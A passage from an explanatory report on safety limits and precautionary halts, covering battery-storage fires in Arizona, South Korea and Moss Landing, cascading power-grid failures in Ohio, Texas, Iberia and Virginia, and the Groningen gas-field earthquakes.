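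APS switched off two other batteries as a precaution, and McMicken never returned to service. The lasting consequence was a change in the rules on gas. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, notes that under the new edition of NFPA 855, vents that relieve an explosion can no longer be the main protection. Owners must instead keep the gas from reaching an explosive concentration, or prove another design by testing a full installation.

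### South Korea's halts and charge caps

South Korea installed storage batteries quickly, often beside wind and solar farms, and more than 20 caught fire between 2017 and spring 2019. BEST Magazine reported that the government asked public institutions, large public buildings and other users to switch their batteries off until it knew the cause of the fires. More than 500 sites stopped, according to Recharge, and the market for new batteries froze. Samsung SDI, one of the two main suppliers, told investors that its sales had taken "a dive".

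The halt covered even batteries that were working normally and within their ratings, because nobody could tell which would catch fire next. The first investigation covered 23 fires. In June 2019, the investigators attributed them to poor protection against electrical faults, unsuitable surroundings, faulty installation and badly integrated controls. Operators could restart under extra safety measures.

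Five more fires followed from August. The one at Yesan is the closest the record has to an experiment. EPRI's *Failure Event* entry for the site reports that the operator raised the charge level from 70% to 95%, and the battery caught fire two days later while it was charged and idle. A single case can't prove that the extra charge caused the fire, but it gave the second investigation reason to examine the batteries themselves.

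That team blamed the batteries for four of the five fires and called charging above 95% a problem, according to Joo's *ESS Fire Secondary Investigation Team* in the newspaper Asia Economy. LG Chem and Samsung SDI rejected the findings, according to BEST Magazine. In February 2020 the government nevertheless limited new batteries to 80% of full charge indoors and 90% outdoors. Breaking the rules carried up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won. The government only recommended the lower levels for existing sites, according to Joo's *New ESS Charging Rate Limited to 80% Indoors and 90% Outdoors*.

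The cap was a compromise between running at full charge and halting. Holding a battery at 90% reduces its usable energy by a tenth, and also reduces the heat it can pass on if a cell fails. The cap does not change the distance between racks or the walls between rooms.

Some owners ignored the 90% charge limit. An outdoor battery at Haenam, which its operator was still charging to 95%, caught fire in May 2020, according to EPRI's *Failure Event* entry. The battery was about two years old, so the limit was probably only a recommendation there.

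It is hard to say how much the caps helped. WECC cites a study of 23 Korean fires before 2019 in which 18 happened above 95% charge. A later count by Asia Economy is less striking, with 22 fires between 91% and 100% charge, 27 between 80% and 90%, and 6 during construction or repair. Neither count shows how the risk changes with charge, because neither includes how many hours the country's batteries spent at each level. If most batteries sit nearly full most of the time, most fires will start in nearly full batteries even if charge makes no difference.

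Asia Economy also found that 23 of the 25 fires since 2021 broke out while the battery was fully charged and idle. An operator who watched for trouble only during charging would have missed nearly all of them.

### Moss Landing, California, 2025

Moss Landing, on the coast south of San Francisco, was once the largest battery site in the world. Its owner, Vistra, built the first of three sections inside the turbine hall of an old power station, with 4,539 racks of NMC cells stacked two high on both floors. The racks had undergone UL 9540A testing. The design was finished before the first edition of NFPA 855 was published, and nobody had to show what would happen if a fire took hold in a hall full of racks.

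The site's water-based cooling system had already malfunctioned in September 2021, spraying battery racks and damaging about 7% of the modules in the first section, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *5 fires in 5 years!*. Vistra shut that section down, investigated, and then brought it back in stages. In February 2022, a leak damaged about ten racks in the second section. Both times, the damage came from water meant to protect the batteries, a risk that a test of a failing cell would not have revealed.

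On 16 January 2025, at 11:00, Vistra began a capacity test on two of the three arrays in the hall. The operator fully charges a battery in such a test to measure how much energy it can still hold. Makers usually recommend one a year, so this was routine. But many operators stay below full charge in daily use, so WECC considers the tests riskier. By WECC's figures, the racks at Moss Landing could hold nearly 1,500 megawatt-hours, while the section was rated at 1,200. This suggests that the test used capacity normally left as a margin.

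The fire alarm went off at 14:48. Firefighters arrived 18 minutes later, and by 16:48 they had turned off the overhead sprinklers, which were having no effect. Around 18:00 flames broke through the roof. The authorities closed the coastal highway and evacuated 1,200 people. Later air monitoring found no significant risk to public health, according to WECC. The fire damaged about 55% of some 100,000 battery modules, according to *Moss Landing Vistra Battery Fire Response* by the EPA, the federal environmental agency overseeing the clean-up. Vistra reported a loss of $400 million, according to Firehouse's *Plans for Oceanfront Battery Storage Plant Dropped After Moss Landing, CA, Blaze*.

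The cause is still unknown, so it would be wrong to say that the capacity test started the fire. WECC's report is not a root-cause analysis, and *Moss Landing's burned battery plant is on fire — again* (Peterson, 2026) reported that California's regulators had reached no finding by September 2026. The layout explains the scale of the damage better than the trigger does. WECC notes that heat passes easily between metal racks that are close together or touching, and that an air gap slows it.

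The shutdown extended beyond the fire. Thermal cameras at Elkhorn, a neighbouring battery owned by the utility PG&E, detected the blaze and shut Elkhorn down automatically. Vistra's other two sections did not burn but also went offline, and Chown reported in 2026 that every battery on the site was still out of service. The second section will never restart because the work would cost more than the battery could earn, according to Batteries International's *‘Too costly’ to repair part of California BESS after Moss Landing fire* (2026). Its precautionary shutdown has become permanent even though it was undamaged and was not found to be unsafe. Vistra is still deciding about the third section, which consists of 122 containers in the open air.

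Disconnecting the site also did not remove the hazard in the burned hall. The ruins caught fire again in February 2025 and smoked for about ten hours. On 18 September 2026, batteries that had been off the grid for twenty months ignited by themselves, and officials told nearby residents to stay indoors. Los Angeles Times' *Another battery fire erupts at Moss Landing* (2026) quotes the local fire chief as saying that crews had not been able to reach 1,500 fully charged batteries because they stood against a wall that might collapse. Good Times' *Moss Landing Battery Fire Renews Small Business Fears* puts the number at about 1,200.

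These batteries are in a safe state only when they hold no charge, so workers have to remove each module and drain it. *Another Moss Landing Fire*, by Hannula and Guild, reports that workers had done this with nearly 40,000 modules by the time of the latest fire and expect to finish by mid-2027.

### Separation as an alternative to halting

The industry's case against blanket halts starts with how rarely cells fail. The American Clean Power Association cites 2012 failure rates from Sandia National Laboratories of between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 40 million cells, and a recent claim of 1 in a billion from CATL, the Chinese battery maker. At the older rates, a site with a million cells would have a 2.5% to 10% chance of a cell failing this way. At CATL's rate, the chance would be 0.1%.

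CATL is reporting on its own product. A more basic weakness of the comparison is that all these rates count defects inside cells, while the association says that most failures with a known cause begin elsewhere. The rates show that a fire is unlikely to start from a defective cell, but they are weak evidence of how often batteries burn.

The argument from separation is stronger because it doesn't depend on a low failure rate. If an enclosure can burn completely without igniting the next, the loss stays at one container and the cause of the fire matters much less. The test is evidence that the spread number, R, is close to zero between enclosures, even if it is far above 1 between cells inside one. Some makers who sell only outdoor containers told WECC that they rely on this kind of evidence and fit no system for stopping runaway inside the container.

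Blanket halts, by contrast, treat batteries in a tested row of containers the same as batteries in an old turbine hall. They also reduce the evening power supply in places that depend on solar energy, where batteries provide much of it. WECC counts about 27 gigawatts of batteries across western North America. The Korean halt stopped hundreds of batteries that never burned, and more fires followed the restart. A halt gives investigators time to find the cause, but the first investigators in Korea did not recognize that high charge might play a part.

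But a large-scale fire test answers a narrower question than whether a site is safe:

- Laboratories usually burn one arrangement once. By counting alone, a single burn without spread rules out only a chance of spread above 95%. The temperatures tell much more, since a neighbour that peaks at 60 °C has a wide margin and one that peaks at 150 °C has almost none.
- UL's procedure makes temperature readings compulsory and most other measurements optional. The results may therefore show nothing about toxic smoke, or about the heat reaching an oil-filled transformer nearby.
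- The wind at a site may be stronger than it was in the test, so an engineer has to calculate its effect on the gap between units.
- The procedure treats explosion separately and assumes that any blast has already opened the enclosure's vents. At McMicken, the blast caused the injuries.
- New containers in a test don't show how the seals, coolant pipes and insulation will hold up after fifteen years outdoors.

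Much of the existing fleet has no such result. The test is new, and Anthrathodiyil notes that many American authorities still enforce earlier editions of NFPA 855.

The industry is right that a fault elsewhere is no reason to switch off a modern outdoor site that has passed a test at its actual spacing and has a separate gas safeguard and a calculation for local wind. That evidence would also meet the milder reading of rule WRSE-02, which accepts a tested barrier as confinement. The owner of a crowded hall of untested racks should have to show where a fire would stop before charging them again. WECC does not go that far. It recommends that owners of older sites review their limits with the manufacturer, lower the maximum charge, run fewer capacity tests, and check the fire protection and notify the fire department before each test.

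## Cascading failure and planned local blackouts in power grids

When a power line fails, the electricity it was carrying shifts almost instantly to other lines and may overload some of them. Battery owners can keep a fire from spreading by leaving enough space between containers, but a power grid has no such gaps because it has to connect power stations to customers.

An overloaded power line heats up, stretches and sags, and may touch a tree. A relay, an automatic protective device, then disconnects (*trips*) the line. Its flow shifts to other lines that are already carrying more than usual. These can overload and trip in turn, until a whole region loses power.

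### Three lines within their ratings

Suppose three identical lines, each rated for 100 megawatts (MW), together carry 240 MW from a group of power stations to a city. Lightning knocks one out.

| Lines in service | Flow on each line (MW) | Demand to cut to get back within the ratings (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 | 0 |
| 2 | 120 | 40 |
| 1 | 240 | 140 |
| 0 | 0 | Too late: the city has lost all 240 |

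Every line had a fifth of its rating to spare before the strike, but the two remaining lines are now over their ratings. The operator can bring them back within their ratings by cutting off a sixth of the city's demand. If another line trips first, the operator has to cut off more than half of the demand.

If any one of the three lines fails, the other two can carry the total flow only if it is 200 MW or less. Slightly above 200 MW, the failure overloads both of them. The spread number therefore jumps instead of rising gradually, and an operator watching each line's own meter would see nothing unusual as the flow passed 200 MW.

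Real lines seldom share the flow equally. Power divides according to each line's impedance, its opposition to alternating current, and not its rating. Suppose three lines are each rated at 100 MW, and line A has half the impedance of line B or line C, so it carries twice as much flow as either. At 200 MW in total, A carries 100 MW and the others carry 50 MW each. Losing A would put 100 MW on each of the others, which is within their rating, but losing B would put 133 MW on A. The safe total is therefore only 150 MW, even though any two of the lines have a combined rating of 200 MW.

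### Limits that allow for the next failure

Grid operators guard against this with the *N-1 criterion*. If N lines, generators and other major components are in service, the grid must stay within its limits after losing any one of them. At 240 MW, the three identical lines fail this criterion although each is within its rating. To meet it, operators must leave a third of the lines' capacity unused. With ten such lines, the unused share would be a tenth.

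The criterion covers one loss at a time. After a line trips, operators need to rearrange the flows before the grid can safely lose anything else. On 4 July 2025, Czech operators had only a couple of minutes to do this, according to *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. A broken wire tripped a 400-kilovolt (kV) line, then generation in one part of the system fell unexpectedly, and other lines became overloaded.

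North American rules also classify limits by what could happen if the grid exceeds them, a distinction that a battery's power rating doesn't make. A *system operating limit* is a value, such as a flow or a voltage, that keeps the grid in an acceptable condition. MRO's *ERO Enterprise Joint IROL Activity Report Evaluates Revised Methods for Establishing IROLs*, from a regional reliability body in the Midwest, describes a stricter subset called *interconnection reliability operating limits*, or IROLs. According to PS-Wiki's glossary entry *Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit*, exceeding an IROL could lead to "instability, uncontrolled separation, or cascading outages" that harm the wider grid. For example, a limit is an IROL if an overload could black out a region, but an ordinary system operating limit if it could at worst black out one small town.

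The grid may exceed each IROL only for a set time, which can't be more than 30 minutes. In *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Interconnection Reliability Operating Limits* (2011), FERC, the American federal energy regulator, approved standards that require reliability coordinators, the bodies that oversee whole regions, to act promptly to prevent or correct a breach. If the 200 MW limit in the example were an IROL, the operator might first ask power stations inside the city to produce 40 MW more. If they couldn't do so in time, the operator could comply only by shedding load, which means disconnecting customers.

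The grace period is based on a judgement about probability. If each of the three lines fails about once a year, the chance that one fails in any given half hour is roughly 1 in 5,800. Grid rules allow that small risk for a short time, while Liu's ruleset would allow no grace period. But the figure is for an average half hour, and lines fail much more often in storms and extreme heat, when the grid is also more likely to be near its limits.

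### Cutting off some customers to keep the rest

In load shedding, the operator deliberately harms people in one area by cutting power to a chosen part of the network, even though they have done nothing wrong and their own supply lines may be working properly. This is easier to defend than most ways of harming a few to benefit many, because the people cut off would also lose power if the grid collapsed.

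On 14 August 2003, the Ohio utility FirstEnergy might have averted a wider blackout if it had cut demand around Cleveland and Akron. Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* reports that American and Canadian investigators found the situation was still manageable for about three and a half hours after high-voltage lines first touched trees. At 4:06 p.m. the failures became uncontrollable, and within seven minutes they had spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Canada. In all, 263 power plants shut down.

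The blackout cut off 61,800 MW of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). It affected an area with about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario, and parts of the United States had no power for two days.

A cut around two cities would have been tiny compared with the eventual loss, but that was harder to see that afternoon than it is in hindsight. If the cut had worked, a manager could not have pointed to a wider blackout to justify it, and customers in Cleveland would have known only that their utility had switched them off on a hot day. A fixed limit with a deadline helps because the manager doesn't have to prove that a disaster was coming.

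#### Texas, February 2021

In Texas the operator did shed load. A severe freeze had disabled power plants and gas wells across the state, and most of the equipment that failed was rated for the temperatures it met, according to FOX Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities*. An average of 34,000 MW of generation was out of service for more than two days, nearly half of the highest winter demand the Texas grid had recorded, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021).

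American grids run at a frequency of 60 hertz, which falls when customers use more power than generators supply. Low frequency can damage generators, so they disconnect automatically after a set time. This deepens the shortage and lowers the frequency further. Early on 15 February, the frequency in Texas stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid that about 26 million people depended on, said the grid would have collapsed if the frequency had stayed that low for nine minutes.

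ERCOT ordered 20,000 MW of rolling blackouts, according to FERC's *Final report February 2021 freeze underscores winterization recommendations* (2021). FERC and NERC's total of 23,418 MW is higher because it includes cuts by neighbouring grids. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power. FOX Weather reports more than 200 deaths, but that figure covers the whole storm, including deaths that would have happened even if the power had stayed on.

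A rolling blackout is supposed to move from one neighbourhood to the next so that nobody is cut off for long. But some Texans had no power for as long as four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*, so the outages clearly did not rotate evenly.

Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. Grid companies normally spare circuits that serve hospitals and other critical sites, along with whoever else is on them. If demand is D, the operator has to cut S, and circuits using E are exempt, each remaining customer is off for this share of the time:

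S / (D − E)

If a grid with 70,000 MW of demand had to cut 20,000 MW and rotated the blackouts among all customers, each would be without power 29% of the time, or about seven hours a day. If half the demand were exempt, the remaining customers would be off 57% of the time, or nearly fourteen hours a day. If 50,000 MW were exempt, the rest would be off all the time and rotation would be impossible. These exemption levels are hypothetical, but each exemption, however reasonable, lengthens the outages for everyone without one.

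The rolling blackouts in Texas cut power to some sites that should have been exempt. The wells and processing plants that supply gas to Texas power plants need electricity, but many of their owners or grid companies had never identified them as critical, so they lost power too, according to *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages* from MMUA, an association of municipal utilities in Minnesota. ERCOT had not anticipated this. There was no complete list of these sites, which is why they were cut off and why nobody knows how much gas supply was lost as a result.

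ERCOT was right to shed load, since a collapse would have cut off everybody, and restarting a frozen grid with half its power plants out could have taken far longer than four days. The poor preparation is harder to excuse, because the list of critical circuits and the rotation plan limit how far the harm spreads, and somebody has to draw them up before the emergency.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

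Four years later, automatic load shedding in Spain and Portugal worked as designed but did not stop either grid from collapsing, and more than 50 million people lost power. A 49-member panel led by experts from unaffected countries investigated the blackout for Europe's grid operators and regulators, and published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's presentation of its findings, calls it the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

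Voltage in an alternating-current grid depends on *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and supplying it raises the voltage. Lightly loaded power lines supply reactive power, so voltage can rise when less power is flowing.

Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. At a ratio of 0.2, for example, a plant producing 500 MW absorbs 100 megavars of reactive power until it shuts down. A plant that disconnects because the voltage is too high therefore raises the voltage at neighbouring plants, which may then disconnect too. The Spanish cascade spread from plant to plant in this way and did not require an overloaded line.

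#### From oscillation to collapse

In the half hour beforehand, power swung back and forth twice between different parts of the network. The Spanish and French operators calmed the swings by connecting more lines and reducing the flow between their countries. Each line then carried less power, which raised the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), an academic analysis, notes that damping an oscillation can also use up the margin against excessive voltage.

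Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence from 12:32, when the voltage began to rise again. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, and small wind and solar units, including rooftop panels, ramped down or disconnected. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, removing 355 MW. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW more in several provinces over the next two seconds. By 12:33:19 the Iberian grid was falling out of step with the rest of Europe, and the last link to France opened five seconds later.

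Load shedding was the right emergency action in Texas but was little use in Spain and Portugal, where it started automatically when the frequency fell. The two countries' defence plans were designed mainly for a shortage of generation, in which disconnecting customers restores the balance. But customers' equipment also absorbs reactive power, and disconnecting it reduces the load on the lines, so load shedding can raise a voltage that is already too high.

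#### Which voltages were permitted

Whether the grid was within its limits depends on which country's rules are applied. According to Power Magazine, Spanish rules allowed voltages of up to 435 kV on the 400 kV network, but only for short periods. Portugal's upper limit was 420 kV, which is also the top of the harmonised European range.

*Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) presents the panel's earlier factual report, which gives voltages for the first two big trips. When the Granada transformer tripped, its 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV, within both the Spanish and the European limits. The last readings before the Badajoz trip were between 429.9 and 434.0 kV, within the Spanish limit but well above the European one. The voltage was climbing quickly, so it may have been higher when the trip occurred.

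The voltage later exceeded 440 kV, or 1.1 times its nominal value, for 16 seconds, but Europe's method for classifying incidents counts such a breach only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (gruizlegal, 2026), from a Spanish legal blog, reproduces the relevant passage of the final report. The high voltage that brought down the grid in Spain and Portugal was therefore not classified as a voltage violation, although the incident as a whole got the highest severity rating.

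The rules required older generators to stay connected up to 435 kV and newer ones up to 440 kV. The grid itself was allowed to run at up to 435 kV, the voltage at which older plants could disconnect. Newer plants had a margin of 5 kV.

#### Plants that tripped too early

Many plants disconnected before the rules allowed. Power Magazine reports that some had protective relays set to trip below the voltage the plants were required to withstand, and that some tripped at once instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports at least ten trips that violated the requirements. Some relays measured the voltage away from the point where the plant joined the grid, so their readings could differ from the voltage at that point.

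The full list of equipment at fault is less clear. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* says that the panel could not establish the cause of most trips in the last group. The Granada reading alone doesn't prove that the transformer tripped wrongly either, since a transformer connects two voltages and the one on the other side may have been too high.

Each owner had a reason to set the relay's trip threshold low, because high voltage can wreck expensive equipment and an unnecessary trip usually loses only a little income. Such a trip would count as a safe failure under IEC 61508, and it was safe for the transformer, but it increased the danger to every plant nearby.

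#### Whether one failure was enough

In June 2025, Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish grid, published its own explanation, *Red Electrica presents report incident 28 April and proposes recommendations*, which attributes the blackout to an accumulation of circumstances that "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". Digital Substation also reports that the operators' calculations showed the grid was N-1 secure on the morning of the blackout.

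If both are right, the grid met the N-1 criterion, but that was not enough to prevent the blackout. N-1 works well when a line trips and the other equipment stays connected. In Spain, the loss of 355 MW at Granada was small for a grid that had been exporting about 5,000 MW. But the outcome depended on how plants elsewhere reacted to the extra voltage, and a calculation that assumed they would follow the rules would have missed the ones that did not.

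Red Eléctrica's explanation also serves the company's interests, because it treats the event as beyond what an operator must prepare for. The panel's findings are less favorable to it. Spain has shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but staff switched them by hand, and only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the voltage was low during the oscillations, and did not have time to reconnect them. Several conventional power stations had also absorbed less reactive power than they should have. In the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

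The legal consequences are not yet settled. In April 2026 Spain's competition and energy regulator, the CNMC, opened nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings against companies in the sector (González, 2026, *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout*). It stressed that opening proceedings did not mean the companies had caused the blackout. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that the CNMC has since calculated its first proposed fines, for minor infringements. Only three cases are in the most serious category, and the companies involved include Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, and the utility Iberdrola.

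A human decision to halt could hardly have helped once the Granada transformer tripped, because the grid lost synchronism with the rest of the European grid 22 seconds later. The panel's main remedies work before that point or faster than a person could. It wants Spain to keep to the 420 kV limit, grid operators to switch reactors automatically, and wind and solar plants to respond to the voltage itself. It also wants operators to investigate every unexpected trip, even a harmless one, since this is how they would find a badly set relay under normal conditions.

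### Data centres that disconnect together

Customers can also leave the grid suddenly. Data centres have batteries and diesel generators for power cuts, and automatic equipment switches to them when the grid voltage moves too far from its normal level. This is prudent for the owner because a dip in voltage can crash the computers.

On 10 July 2024 a fault occurred on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres. The grid's relays cleared the fault normally. But according to the American Public Power Association, about 1,500 MW of demand vanished at once because the customers' own equipment had disconnected, which the grid operators had not anticipated. In *Data Center Event*, a presentation for NERC, Bauer (2025) counts about 60 separate connections, at 25 to 30 substations, that each dropped between 2 and 85 MW.

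An engineer who checked the effect of losing one connection at a time would have found nothing alarming, since the largest was 85 MW. But all sixty connections were sensitive to the same disturbance, which makes this a common cause failure in the terms of ISO 12100. The spread number, R, does not capture this kind of failure. Even if no data centre's disconnection caused another's, so that R was zero, the grid would still lose 1,500 MW.

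Losing demand is the reverse of the Texas problem. Generators briefly produce too much, so frequency and voltage rise. In Virginia the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and the voltage stayed below 1.1 times nominal, so the event did little harm. A larger loss could push the voltage high enough for generators to trip, and the failure would then spread as it did in Spain.

NERC had already set up a task force on large loads in August 2024. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* then warned operators and planners to expect such losses even when the grid clears a fault correctly. In 2025 NERC issued an alert that recommended action on large loads and required grid companies and planners to report back by 28 January 2026, according to *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*, a summary by the compliance firm Certrec.

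About 1,500 MW disconnected again in February 2025. On 22 July 2026, roughly six months after the reporting deadline, another fault on a 230 kV line in the same area sent about 3,800 MW to backup power, according to *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation for PJM, the regional grid operator. It was the largest event of this kind that PJM had seen. Henry's *Large Load Risk* puts the loss at roughly 3,000 MW. Either figure is at least twice the 2024 loss.

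PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, well within the 30 that NERC's standards allow. But Emanuel Bernabeu, the chair of its operating committee, said the data centres "should not disconnect from the grid." He thinks their equipment is too sensitive and reacts too early.

The data centres' owners can reply that their equipment did what they bought it to do. Both sides are right about their own system. Owners benefit from sensitive settings, but everybody connected to the grid bears the risk, so owners have little reason to change the settings voluntarily. A rule requiring large customers to stay connected through a short dip would deal with that, much as Spain's rules were meant to do for generators. Spain's experience suggests that somebody also has to check the settings.

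### What software may do without an operator

Grid operators already leave some of their most drastic decisions to machines. A relay trips a line in a fraction of a second, and automatic load shedding cuts power to whole districts without human approval when the frequency falls too low. These devices follow fixed rules that engineers chose in advance, and an investigator can check afterwards whether each one followed its settings.

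Grid operators have used machine learning for more modest purposes. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes systems that improve forecasts and give control-room staff "real-time insights and recommendations" in critical moments, to help them make faster, better-informed decisions. PJM was still experimenting a year earlier. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports lessons from its trials and lists five needs that a grid operator must meet to deploy the technology successfully and keep it running.

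Leaving the decision to staff is reasonable when they have time to act. In Ohio they had more than three hours, and a program that recommended cutting demand around Cleveland could have helped even if a person had taken twenty minutes to agree. In Spain, a recommendation to connect the idle reactors would have been useful at 12:25, but after 12:32:57 only an automatic device could have made a difference. The panel recommends automatic control of the reactors, which can follow a fixed rule and doesn't need machine learning.

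## Earthquakes from the Groningen gas field

Gas extraction from the Groningen field in the north of the Netherlands has caused earthquakes in the same villages for decades. Unlike a power cut, which ends when the operator reconnects the customers, the earthquakes have continued since regular production ended in October 2023. Most of the income from the gas went to the state, so the whole country benefited while one province had the earthquakes.

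The gas lies in porous sandstone about three kilometres underground. As wells remove the gas, the pressure in the pores falls and the weight of the rock above squeezes the sandstone. Old faults cut through the layer, so it compacts unevenly, and stress builds up along a fault until it slips.

### A permitted volume and an assumed maximum

The Nederlandse Aardolie Maatschappij (NAM), a joint company of Shell and ExxonMobil, began producing gas from the field in 1963. By the 2000s two figures served as rated limits. One was a ten-year production cap that averaged 42.5 billion cubic metres (bcm) a year. It limited how fast NAM emptied the field, but it was not based on what the houses above could withstand. From 2010 GasTerra, the company that sold the gas, treated the cap as a sales target, according to *Groningers before Gas* (2023), the report of the Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into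 Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen.

The other figure was the strongest earthquake the field could produce. KNMI, the Dutch meteorological institute, put this at magnitude 3.9 in 2004. Its study gave a probability distribution, with an 84% chance that the maximum was no higher than 3.9. People stopped mentioning the rest of the distribution, and a director of NAM told the inquiry that he had read 3.9 as "a solid upper limit". Officials and engineers concluded that the field could cause only minor damage.

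Magnitude was also a poor guide to damage, because it measures the energy released at the source. Groningen's earthquakes are shallow, and the soft clay and peat above them can amplify the shaking. The Committee of Inquiry notes that two Groningen quakes of magnitude 3.6 and 3.4 shook the ground as hard as the magnitude 5.8 quake at Roermond, in the south of the country, in 1992. For years no network measured how hard the ground shook, so few people realised this.

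### Huizinge and the record output of 2013

On 16 August 2012 an earthquake of magnitude 3.6, the strongest so far, struck near the village of Huizinge. People ran out of their homes, and damage claims rose from tens or hundreds a year to thousands.

Two employees of the mining regulator, Staatstoezicht op de Mijnen (State Supervision of Mines), then analysed the Groningen quakes separately from those of other Dutch gas fields. They concluded that stronger quakes were possible and that the data were too limited to determine a maximum magnitude. The regulator wrote to the minister of economic affairs on 22 January 2013. Its letter, *Aardbevingen in de provincie Groningen* (2013), attributes seven quakes of magnitude 3 or more in ten years to gas production. In a parliamentary motion, *Gaswinning Groningen-veld*, Klaver and Van Tongeren (2013) quote the regulator's advice to reduce production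 as fast and as far as was realistic, and ask for a cut of 40%.

Former heads of the regulator told the inquiry that they would have stopped production at a smaller field at once after quakes this strong. They felt unable to do so at Groningen because much of the country heated its homes with this gas, which has a lower energy content than gas from other fields. Ordinary boilers could burn other gas only if it was first diluted with nitrogen.

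The crucial question was therefore how much Groningen gas the country needed, and the ministry already had an estimate. In November 2012 GasTerra had told civil servants that nitrogen plants could convert 20 bcm of other gas a year, so about 27 bcm from Groningen would be enough. The civil servants did not pass this on to the minister, Henk Kamp, who ordered more studies and left production unchanged.

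In 2013 NAM produced 54 billion cubic metres of gas, twice GasTerra's estimate of what was needed and 27% above the average under the cap. This was permitted because the cap limited total production over ten years. NAM's consent dated from 2007, and the company did not submit an updated plan until December 2012, according to the economics ministry's draft decision, *Ontwerp instemmingsbesluit gaswinning Groningen* (2014). In spring 2013 GasTerra warned the ministry that output would be high and that it could still influence the total. Civil servants told GasTerra to carry on. GasTerra's supervisory board later gave the year's sales performance ten out of ten.

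Nobody can say which later quakes the extra gas caused. But when Staatstoezicht op de Mijnen reviewed NAM's new plan, it found that the risk to residents was as high as it had been in January 2013.

### From caps to closure

Kamp proposed a limit of 40 bcm for 2014. The finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, wanted a higher limit because of the budget, and the cabinet settled on 42.5 bcm. The winter was mild, so GasTerra had to look for enough buyers to reach the limit.

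Further cuts came largely from the courts. Groningen's local authorities and residents' groups appealed, and in November 2015 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, set a lower production level than the minister had. In 2017 it annulled a decision to allow 21.6 bcm a year for five years, because the minister had not properly considered residents' safety. That year another court ordered prosecutors to investigate whether NAM was criminally liable, after which Shell and ExxonMobil became much more willing to negotiate an end to production.

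A magnitude 3.4 earthquake at Zeerijp in January 2018 led a new minister, Eric Wiebes, to announce that production would stop by 2030. After another magnitude 3.4 earthquake in 2019, the cabinet brought the date forward. Regular production ended in October 2023, and the government kept the field available for one more winter in case of extreme cold, as DW's *Netherlands closes Groningen gas field over quake fears* reported. Reuters' *Dutch Senate Approves Law to Permanently Close Shell, Exxon-Operated Groningen Gas Field* describes the April 2024 vote that made the closure permanent.

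About 450 billion cubic metres of gas, one and a half times what the European Union used in 2023, will probably stay underground for good, according to Natural Gas World's *Goodbye Groningen* (2024). Voříšek reported in *Production at the EU's largest gas field ends for good* (2024) that Shell and ExxonMobil had gone to court to claim their lost profits from the Dutch state.

Each reduction the regulator recommended turned out to be possible, although the ministry had often claimed that supply left no room for cuts. The government could have stopped production sooner if it had prepared. In 2014 the company that runs the gas network considered another nitrogen plant, which would have cost about €500 million. The oil companies lobbied against it, and in 2016 the finance ministry left the decision to the next cabinet. As a result, the government didn't have the plant when it wanted to cut production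 faster.

### The individual-risk norm

Until 2015, there was no limit on the risk to residents. On 3 November that year, in his letter to parliament *Gaswinning Groningen-veld* (2015), Kamp adopted a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the annual risk of death. It covers anyone in or near a building who could be killed if a gas earthquake brought down all or part of it. Existing buildings may temporarily carry a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 if they are strengthened within a reasonable time. Buildings above that level get priority for strengthening.

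Someone who lives for 50 years in a house exactly at the norm has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying this way. Because the norm applies to each person individually, it does not limit the total number of deaths. If 100,000 people lived exactly at the norm, one death a year would be expected, and if a million people did, ten would be expected. The deaths would also be clustered, since one strong earthquake shakes thousands of houses at once. The regulator had also asked for a calculation of this *group risk*, and an advisory committee was still working on a method when Kamp wrote.

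That committee also proposed a rule it called "hand on the tap". KNMI had mapped the ground acceleration expected in each place. If a new earthquake exceeded the value on the map, NAM would have to reduce production there. Unlike the ten-year cap, the rule would have tied production to how hard the ground shook. Kamp postponed his decision on the rule.

The Committee of Inquiry calls the norm extremely one-sided because it counts only deaths from collapse. By the end of 2022 there had been almost 1,600 earthquakes and more than 267,000 damage reports, and about 85,000 of the cases handled involved repeated damage. No one had died or been physically injured in a quake, according to Natural Gas World. The harm consisted of cracked and propped-up houses, unsellable homes, lost sleep and stress. Research that the committee cites links repeated damage to health problems that could shorten lives.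 In October 2022 a quake of magnitude 3.1 led to 19 reports of acutely unsafe buildings, one of which needed safety measures, while the oil companies held that production was technically safe.

### Earthquakes after closure

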